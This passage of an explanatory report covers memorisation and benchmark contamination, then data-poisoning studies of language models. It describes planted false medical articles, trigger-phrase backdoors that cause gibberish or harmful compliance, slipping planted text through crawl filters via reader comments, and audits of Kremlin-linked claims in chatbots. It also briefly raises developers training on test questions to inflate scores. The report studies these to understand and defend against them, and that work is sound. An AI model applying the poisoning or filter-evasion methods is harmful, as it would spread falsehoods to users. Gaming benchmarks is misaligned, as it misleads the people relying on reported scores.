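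Even with public puzzles, models don't always favour the published solution. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid. A model that had memorised the original solution should have chosen it more often than its general habits would predict. For the three models with a usable prediction, the excess was between 0.2 and 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. However, the puzzles may not have been in the training data, in which case the models had no solutions to memorise.

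*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed examples from 53 puzzles set by the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language. Models sometimes gave answers that nobody could have derived from the remaining text. They may have memorised the published answers or filled the gap with patterns from more familiar languages, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

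### Leaked test questions

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in training data. Researchers call this contamination. It doesn't make a model produce falsehoods, but it can hide how often the model will produce them on new questions. If a share c of the test has leaked, and the model gets a share a of the leaked questions and b of the others right, then

inflation of the score = c × (a − b)

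Suppose that 14% of the questions have leaked, and that the model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the rest. Its score is then 73.5% instead of 70%. Leaked questions are also no longer held-out data. As a model memorises them, its test error falls along with its training error, and the usual sign of overfitting disappears.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. A web search found much of the wording and the right answer for 13.8% of them. The researchers then hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing text. This tests memorisation because knowing the subject doesn't usually reveal how an examiner worded a wrong option.

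Five of the six models reproduced between 13% and 21% of the hidden options exactly. GPT-4o reproduced 15.6%, and Qwen3-235B had the highest rate at 21.4%. This is fairly good evidence that the models had seen some of the questions, though an exact match can be a lucky guess. For example, a model may well suggest 40 if the other options are 10, 20 and 30.

Reddy M and Karmakar's headline figure is much higher, with 72.5% of the questions triggering signs of memorisation, but it includes cases in which the model reproduced only half the words of an option or filled in one missing word in the question. Filling in missing words is close to what language models learn to do on any text. Their figure for DeepSeek-R1 is also suspicious. The model never reproduced an option exactly, yet it matched at least half the words in 76.6% of cases and answered only 29% of questions correctly in a related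 test, barely better than chance. Long, rambling responses could produce this pattern, since they would contain many of an option's words without matching it exactly.

In the related test, GPT-4o reworded 100 other MMLU questions, partly by describing people and things instead of naming them. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 83.3% to 68.8%. Some of the reworded questions may simply have been harder. The differences between subjects are unreliable because each subject had only about 17 questions. The averages by subject also imply a drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.

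The researchers estimate that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4. The web search and the hidden options make contamination likely, but they don't establish how much it raises scores.

Some developers may include test questions in the training data on purpose to get a higher score. This resembles data poisoning, since someone changes the training data to change what the model does. But NIST's definition of data poisoning requires an adversary, so it wouldn't normally cover this case, where the developer is misleading customers rather than attacking the model.

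### Memorisation in code models

In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues measured memorisation in eight open models that write or analyse code, using 19 benchmarks. They made progressively larger changes to each input, all small enough that a person would ignore them, and recorded each model's performance at every level. Their sensitivity score is the largest drop between one level and the next. If performance falls from 0.90 to 0.85, then to 0.35 and 0.30, the sensitivity is 0.50. They expect performance to collapse suddenly when a model has memorised the input and to decline gradually when it has learned the underlying pattern.

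StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was in its training data. QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Sensitivity was below 0.3 for summarising code and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. It was low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspected had leaked. On Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, it was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, which covers security flaws, it was below 0.1.

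Djiré and colleagues say that the low scores suggest real generalisation, but the scores could also reflect poor performance throughout, because a model that fails on the original input has little accuracy left to lose. High scores are also ambiguous because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model may be sensitive to small changes if it knows too little about the task. The method is therefore more useful for identifying possible memorisation than for proving it.

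A model that has memorised a riddle keeps its answer when the text changes, but in these tests a model that has memorised a program is supposed to lose its answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how both can happen. A small edit that changes the meaning may leave enough of the old text to trigger the old answer, while a paraphrase that preserves the meaning may remove the familiar words the model relied on. Nobody knows in advance how close the match has to be, so almost any result can look like memorisation afterwards. Using both kinds of edit on the same question, as Malek and colleagues did, makes researchers less likely to blame memorisation wrongly.

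### When memorisation is harmless or necessary

Verbatim recall can be accurate. All nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested continued a popular riddle about an echo almost word for word and wrote nothing false. A model that could only replay a corpus of true statements would never hallucinate, but it would be useless as a language model because it couldn't answer a question or summarise a letter that the corpus didn't contain.

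*Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) deals with the same problem in a program that generates levels for a puzzle game. A generator that copied its training levels would do well on every other measure of quality, so the researchers counted how many of the 100 squares differed between each new level and the most similar of 450,000 training levels. Unrelated levels share many squares, so they made the same comparison for 50,000 levels held out of training. The two sets of distances were about the same, which is good evidence against copying. Researchers could use a similar baseline for text, since two people writing independently will also share some common phrases.

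Some memorisation is necessary. A model that has learned only the rule for English plurals will write "oxes", and it has to memorise "oxen" to handle new sentences about oxen correctly. Djiré and colleagues cite research suggesting that memorisation may be a prerequisite for effective generalisation. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, can only be memorised. Developers want to avoid a model that stores the exact wording of its examples, or applies a stored answer where it doesn't belong.

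### Remedies for memorised answers

Removing duplicates is the most direct way to stop a model from seeing the same text thousands of times. The evidence for it here is indirect. The riddles that every model could recite circulate widely online, and no model could recite some of the others, but Fascendini and colleagues didn't retrain a model on data without the copies. Removal is also incomplete because, as Reddy M and Karmakar point out, paraphrases escape filters that look for shared runs of words. If someone changes every eighth word of a riddle, a filter that looks for eight identical words in a row will find no match. Removing duplicates may also have a drawback, since Miao and Kearns found that repeating some examples can lower hallucination.

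Varied examples might train a model to answer a question as it is worded. Fascendini and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on questions that look like riddles but need different kinds of answer, and leave open whether this would work or help with anything other than riddles. The training set would need riddles with and without tricks, or the model might learn to treat every riddle as having no trick. Too much fine-tuning can itself cause memorisation. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an overtrained model scored 1.7 points lower than a normal one on GSM8K when the question began with a harmless phrase such as "That's a great question!"

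The evidence is better for having the model work through the question, though the benefit is limited. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that structured prompts reliably improved answers to altered puzzles, but models still did worse on them than on the originals. Malek and colleagues found that models that reason before answering generally did better on the easy versions, and o3 scored 74.2% on the full set of 97, compared with 87.6% on the originals. Retrieval seems less promising, because a search for an altered riddle is likely to return the original and its answer.

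Fresh or altered tests give a better idea of how a model will do on new questions, though they don't repair the model. Reddy M and Karmakar cite a version of MMLU that other researchers rebuilt to avoid contamination. Models scored lower on it, and their ranking changed. The ambiguous sentences in the GSM-Symbolic rerun showed that such tests need careful checking. New questions can also leak as soon as someone publishes them. Templates delay this by supplying new numbers indefinitely, although a model may eventually learn the template too.

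## False medical claims planted in training data

Some claims in training data are false from the start, unlike a memorised riddle answer, which is at least correct for the original riddle. A model that learns such a false claim well will repeat it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical articles in a training set and measured how few it took to change what a model wrote.

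The training set was The Pile, a public collection that combines medical papers with web pages, books, court opinions and computer code. The researchers chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, these topics appear in The Pile more than 14 million times. Most mentions are in papers and abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, but many are on ordinary web pages, which people can publish without expert review.

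Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 150,000 false articles. They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on only the original data. For the other six, false articles about one of the three fields replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. In further tests, the researchers used much smaller shares of false articles about vaccines, down to 0.001% of tokens.

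### How far harmful answers rose

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model an opening to continue, such as the name of a drug followed by "risks". Reviewers read hundreds of the resulting passages without knowing which model had produced them, and marked the harmful ones. This test is narrower than one for falsehood, because some false statements, such as a wrong date in a drug's history, are harmless.

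When false vaccine articles made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of the models' answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. At 0.001%, more than 7% still did. The poisoned models also produced more harmful text about medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as finding that, in a larger run, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles increased harmful content by "4.8 percent". This must mean percentage points, because a relative rise of that size would be too small to detect in a few hundred passages. A summary for clinicians by Carew gives the P value as 0.038. If the articles had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about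 once in 26 experiments. That alone is modest evidence that the articles had an effect, but the higher error rate at the higher dose strengthens it.

### Why medical benchmarks showed no difference

The poisoned models did as well as the clean one on standard medical tests, including MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from professional exams. Suppose 20 of those questions are about vaccines, and the false articles make the model wrong on 5% more of them. The model would lose one question, which is well within the test's margin of error of about 35 questions either way for a score near 50%.

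The tests' multiple-choice format may also hide the damage. The models wrote the harmful passages in response to open-ended prompts, but each test question has only a few fixed answers, and the planted claim may not be one of them.

A model's benchmark score can also fall for reasons other than the falsehoods it was trained on. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities, and its MMLU score fell by 4.39 points. When they trained another copy the same way on true statements, its score fell almost as much. The 0.31-point difference was well within the range of chance, so nearly all of the decline came from the extra training.

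### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many as they used with 100 billion tokens, so the estimate assumes that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this assumption, at least for another kind of attack.

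Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

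The researchers measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for text that looks random. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 for every model. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. The two effects seem roughly to cancel out.

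The same pattern appeared when a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. None of these attacks was meant to teach a model false claims. Gibberish isn't a hallucination in the sense used here, and a model can switch to German without saying anything false.

Clean documents rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so almost nothing in them contradicts what the poisoned documents teach. False claims may behave differently, because a false claim about a common drug competes with every true statement about that drug. The topics that Alber and colleagues chose have well over 200,000 mentions each on average, so 250 false documents would be outnumbered by about 800 to one. With the same number of false documents in a dataset 20 times as large, the ratio would be about 16,000 to one.

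Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, provide a partial test using opinions. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often a model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the same company. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens in its training can be calculated.

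| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift in the base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

In the base models, similar numbers of planted tokens had similar effects even when their shares of the data differed tenfold. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding better than Alber and colleagues' assumption. But the models were small, and ordinary text probably contradicts praise for Boeing less often than it contradicts a false claim about a vaccine. It is still unclear how many documents it takes to plant a false medical claim in a very large model when much of the other training text contradicts that claim.

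### How overall quality falls as the poisoned share grows

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its data, ε, increases. They define the damage as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a clean model) − 1

In the training runs, Δ was roughly Cε^a, where C is a constant. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

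A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, with a loss of θ² on clean data and (θ − 1)² on poisoned data. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²

The minimum is at θ = ε, where the loss on clean data is ε². Halder and colleagues prove that the clean loss grows quadratically in this way whenever the losses are smooth and the clean loss has a well-defined minimum. The parameters move in proportion to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only with the square of that movement. A fractional exponent therefore requires something that isn't smooth.

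Their explanation involves heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A strict limit on the influence of extreme examples discards some of that information, while a looser limit lets poisoned examples do more damage. The best limit depends on ε, and this dependence produces a fractional exponent.

They calculate the exponent exactly for a regression model in which the chance that an example is larger than t is t^(−q). The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters stays in a fixed ratio to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q if examples first become far more plentiful than parameters. With q = 3, these are 0.6 and about 1.33, so removing 90% of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second, compared with 100 if the exponent were 2.

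Halder and colleagues present the link between this regression model and real language models as a hypothesis. Their measure, Δ, is also of little use for detecting any particular falsehood, because it averages over all clean text. It can be close to zero for a model that repeats a planted claim every time someone asks about it.

### Planted falsehoods and ordinary ones

Most false statements get into training data without an attack. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that invite common misconceptions. The larger models they tested were generally less truthful, presumably because they had learned popular falsehoods better. Those models are long out of date, and post-training has since made such errors less common.

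Language models still produce false medical claims. *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites studies in which models produced arguments for vaccine scepticism and alternative cancer treatments, often with long, scientific-sounding explanations. Alber and colleagues call the effect of existing misinformation in training data "incidental" data poisoning, although NIST's definition excludes it because no adversary is involved. Careful sources can also add outdated claims to the data, since PubMed still contains papers recommending treatments that better evidence has superseded.

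Tian and Rizoiu studied a real rumour from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook users misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models on the posts and asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers, 15 included a claim of arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text.

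Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. A fact-checker who searched the answers for 183 would therefore have missed more than half of the false ones. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. The model learned the false story from passages that said "arrests for arson", even with the correct number, 24, but not from passages that described criminal charges, even with 183.

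People can also repeat a planted falsehood because they believe it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes researchers who published information about a made-up disease and found that chatbots presented it as real. The chatbots may have learned of the disease in training or found it through a search. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three scientists in India then cited the invented research as genuine in a journal article, since retracted. A model trained on that article would learn the planted claim from scientists who believed it.

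Models repeat both planted and ordinary errors in their training data, but only an attacker adapts to the defence. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run publicly released filters on a text before posting it. Claims that Kremlin-linked sites have poisoned commercial chatbots are disputed, but a developer choosing a filter still has to consider whether it would stop someone who knows how it works.

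### Why abstention and resampling can miss a planted claim

Suppose a training set contains 100 statements about the right dose of an obscure drug, and 80 of them give a false dose that an attacker planted. As with the sentences about Canberra and Sydney, training pulls the model towards the proportions in the data, so it gives the false dose a probability of about 0.8. The model has neither overfitted nor underfitted, and it is well calibrated to its data, but finding out that it is badly calibrated to the truth requires a source outside that data.

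Training a model to abstain when it is unsure won't help much here. A model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 75% will still give the false dose. Penalizing errors on tests could teach it to decline this question, but only if whoever writes the test knows the true dose and thinks to ask about it.

Resampling has a similar weakness. The table shows what happens when a model answers twice, independently, and there are only two possible answers.

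| Probability of the false answer | Both answers false | Answers disagree | Both answers true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.5% | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.80 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | 90.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

Keeping only answers that agree with each other works well against a weakly learned falsehood, and could remove many errors at the lowest doses that Alber and colleagues tried. It fails once the model has learned the falsehood well. If the model gives the false answer with probability 0.8, this method removes most of the few true answers and keeps most of the false ones.

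### Filtering and provenance

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted where outsiders can add to a web page, such as in reader comments, would get through the steps that turn pages into training data. They simulated the process without posting anything on real websites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters they used.

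The filters removed most of the planted text, but they also removed most pages with ordinary comments. Those pages passed 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. The filters score a whole page on whether it looks like good English prose, so a fluent false claim on a well-written page can pass. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed the strings that trigger gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims, since a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

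Graf and colleagues suggest using a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have changed it, to guard against planted claims. Developers could treat comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find late additions. These methods can catch lies that nobody has identified yet. They would also lose some honest material, which could be a large part of what exists for languages or subjects with little text online.

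Claims from reputable sources can also be false. The invented disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and an authentic but old paper in PubMed may recommend the wrong treatment.

### Further training on clean data

Some planted effects fade with further training. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching attack, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether their attacks would survive realistic post-training. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples removed much of the preference for the favoured company, and more of it in larger models. But in an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), three of the four types of attack still had a measurable effect after post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

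Planted facts may be harder to remove than planted preferences. Tian and Rizoiu taught a Qwen model false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then continued training it on clean text that didn't mention the affected countries. The model gave the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 afterwards.

Training on the true capitals corrected the model's direct answers, but the model did not always use the true capitals in other tasks. In one test, a game, a program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its answers in the game led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. A model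 that had never learned the false capitals but received the same corrective training reached 88.4% in the game.

The corrected model rarely still acted on the false capital. It led to that card on only 25 of 825 boards, and its answers to the yes-or-no questions were close to random. The damage was much smaller when the researchers had added false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, and the model then scored 82.7% in the game after correction. Planted falsehoods on the web usually appear alongside true statements, so the milder result is probably closer to what happens in practice. Both results come from a few runs of one model, but they suggest that developers should test whether a model can use a corrected fact as well as state it.

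Alber and colleagues tried instructing their poisoned models to follow the best medical evidence, supplying them with text retrieved from 23 million PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced harmful answers. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* notes that the models had no training in following instructions or using retrieved text, so the first two remedies might work better on a modern chatbot.

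### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success when they checked each of the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph. This is a database of statements that each link two medical concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Their version has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 statements.

GPT-4 first breaks an answer into statements of the same form. A smaller model then matches each term to the nearest one in the graph, such as "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the resulting statement, the check marks it as false. Negative statements need an extra step, because the graph records mainly positive links. For "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program looks for a treatment link between aspirin and that kind of stroke, finds none, and accepts the statement as true.

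Three numbers describe how well the check works on whole passages. Recall is the share of harmful passages that it flags, here 91.9%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful, here 80.3%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 ÷ 1.722 = 0.857

F1 does not count harmless passages that the check correctly does not flag, and precision depends on how common harmful passages are. The supplement also reports an accuracy of 78.1%, which implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

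Harmful passages should be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 answers are harmful, close to the rate Alber and colleagues found at the lowest dose. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the check would flag 64 of the harmful answers and about 525 harmless ones, so only one alert in nine would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alert only prompts a second look, but not if it blocks the answer.

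An incomplete graph probably causes some of the false alarms, because the check treats any statement missing from the graph as false. When the researchers tried another medical database, which records few links between diseases and treatments, precision fell to 72.1%.

The check doesn't depend on why an answer is false, so it can catch a wrong guess as well as a planted claim. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says the check works with any model and on ordinary computers. But it is only as reliable as the graph, which an algorithm compiled from papers in PubMed. If a false claim gets into enough of those papers, the graph may contain it, and the check will accept it.

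## Kremlin-linked claims in chatbots: poisoning or a shortage of good sources

Experiments show that planted text can change what a model writes, but proving that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot is harder because outsiders can't inspect its training data. The best-known accusation concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Its report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), described a deliberate campaign to influence AI models.

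Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found in a later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), that only 5% of answers supported such claims. They blamed data voids, which are topics with so few reliable sources that poor ones dominate search results.

### How NewsGuard reached 33%

According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, NewsGuard had traced 207 provably false claims to the network. Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian site United24 Media, says NewsGuard put 15 of the claims to ten chatbots, with each claim in three styles of prompt, which gave 450 answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of the answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

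NewsGuard's strongest example was the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated this as fact, often citing Pravda articles. These citations are better evidence of the network's influence than the 33% figure, because a chatbot could repeat a claim that it picked up from one of the many other places where the claim circulates.

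The evidence of intent is also fairly strong. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently with few human readers in mind. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark doesn't show that the effort worked, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

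### Training data and search results

A false web page can reach a chatbot's answers through training data or through a web search, and NIST's definition of data poisoning covers only tampering with training data. Reports on Pravda often confused the two routes. NewsGuard's own summary says that the network infiltrated chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) told readers that the articles had entered the training data. The popular term "LLM grooming" covers both. "RAG poisoning", a term that the British think tank Demos uses for planting pages where chatbots will find them, refers only to search. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

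The links that NewsGuard found are evidence that the chatbots got the claims by searching the web, because a model that learned a claim in training can repeat it without finding a page. The timing also suggests search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Chatbots tested in early 2025 therefore could not have learned much from that site through Common Crawl, although developers also collect pages themselves and the network's other sites may have entered the archive earlier.

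### The audit by Alyukov and colleagues

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok-2. They asked each chatbot 13 questions in English in each of eight separate sessions, four from Manchester and four from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Each prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. All four chatbots could search the web, and each determined automatically whether to do so.

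Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four did both. The links were concentrated in answers to questions about obscure claims.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
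| Detailed claims modelled on Pravda stories, such as 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The researchers reasoned that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models, its links should have appeared across all types of question. Instead, the chatbots cited it where they could find little else, as one would expect with a data void. Most of the answers with Pravda links rejected the claim or warned that it was unverified, though ten described the reports as conflicting.

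### How strong is the case for data voids?

The 34 links are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only five questions and two chatbots. Copilot supplied 28 of them and cited Pravda in all eight sessions on three of the questions. Repeating a question shows that Copilot is consistent, but gives little evidence of how it would handle other obscure topics. Five questions picked at random from the 13 would miss all three well-known claims about 20% of the time. The pattern fits a data void, but it could easily be a coincidence.

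Poisoned training data could also produce this pattern. There are few true statements to counter a planted claim about a laboratory in Armenia, so a model that had learned from Pravda would probably also do worst on obscure questions.

The audit also explains the Pravda links better than it explains the false answers. At least 17 of the 21 false answers contained none. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited the network. Gemini may have used other unreliable pages, repeated something from its training data, or guessed.

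Alyukov and colleagues can't fully rule out hallucination, which they define as a model making up information and presenting it as fact. Under the broader definition used here, all 21 false answers count as hallucinations if the chatbots stated them as fact, whether they invented the claims or took them from a source. The researchers doubt that the chatbots invented them because none of the answers included a made-up web address and different chatbots supported the same false claims.

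Neither reason is strong. A chatbot that searches the web can copy real addresses from its results and still get the facts wrong. Any two chatbots that get a yes-or-no question wrong will agree, because there is only one wrong answer. Two chatbots that independently gave the same wrong birthday would be much more suspicious, because there are 364 wrong dates. Gemini's verdicts also differed between sessions 17% of the time on average, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots, as one would expect if it was sometimes guessing.

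### Voids that someone creates

A data void can also be part of an attack. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how Russian state media reported that Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor, had been killed in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Nobody had reason to write about a Danish pilot of that name before the story appeared, so there was almost no other coverage to compete with the false reports. Chatbots from You.com and Meta both repeated the story.

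Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does. Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a network meant to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This argument about Pravda's strategy is reasonable, but Pravda mostly copies other people's stories, and whoever invented the pilot created the void before Pravda was involved.

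Voids also arise without any attack. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. A chatbot may therefore lack good sources on a topic that those newspapers have covered thoroughly. Languages with few speakers have a similar problem. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

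The poisoning and data void explanations are therefore partly compatible. A shortage of good sources helps explain why a chatbot relies on a bad page that a propaganda campaign may have created.

### Why later audits disagree

The difference between 33% and 5% is too large to be chance, but the two audits used different chatbots and different questions. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The last complaint seems wrong about the headline figure, since NewsGuard reported debunked claims separately. But the wording of the questions clearly matters. The question about Truth Social, which had misled six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, produced no Pravda links in the later audit's 32 answers.

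*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also supports this, with results from 300 queries about the war in five languages. Chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the study came from the Pravda network, so focusing on that network alone can miss most of the Russian state material that chatbots cite.

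Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, 52% rejected or debunked them, and 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing the source's background. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the study covered 3,000 answers from five models. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers instead of ChatGPT. The result may therefore not reflect what ordinary users see.

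The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that repeated it with a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34% of all its answers and Claude in about 20%.

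Some of the claims GDI tested may be true. GDI describes them as "contested or false", and one was that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, which no mainstream outlet had reported. The lack of coverage that makes a topic a void also makes it hard for an auditor to establish the truth. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral sometimes said that Russia had taken the village and once said that there was no evidence of it. Varying answers don't prove that a model is inventing things, because a chatbot that searches may find different pages or weigh them differently.

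In the largest audit, however, fewer than 10% of chatbots' answers agreed with Kremlin propaganda narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. For this audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. In the abstract of *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they criticise earlier audits for using few questions, choosing them by unclear methods and neglecting the variation in models' answers.

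| Audit | Questions about | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims that Pravda had spread | Repeated the claim | 33% |
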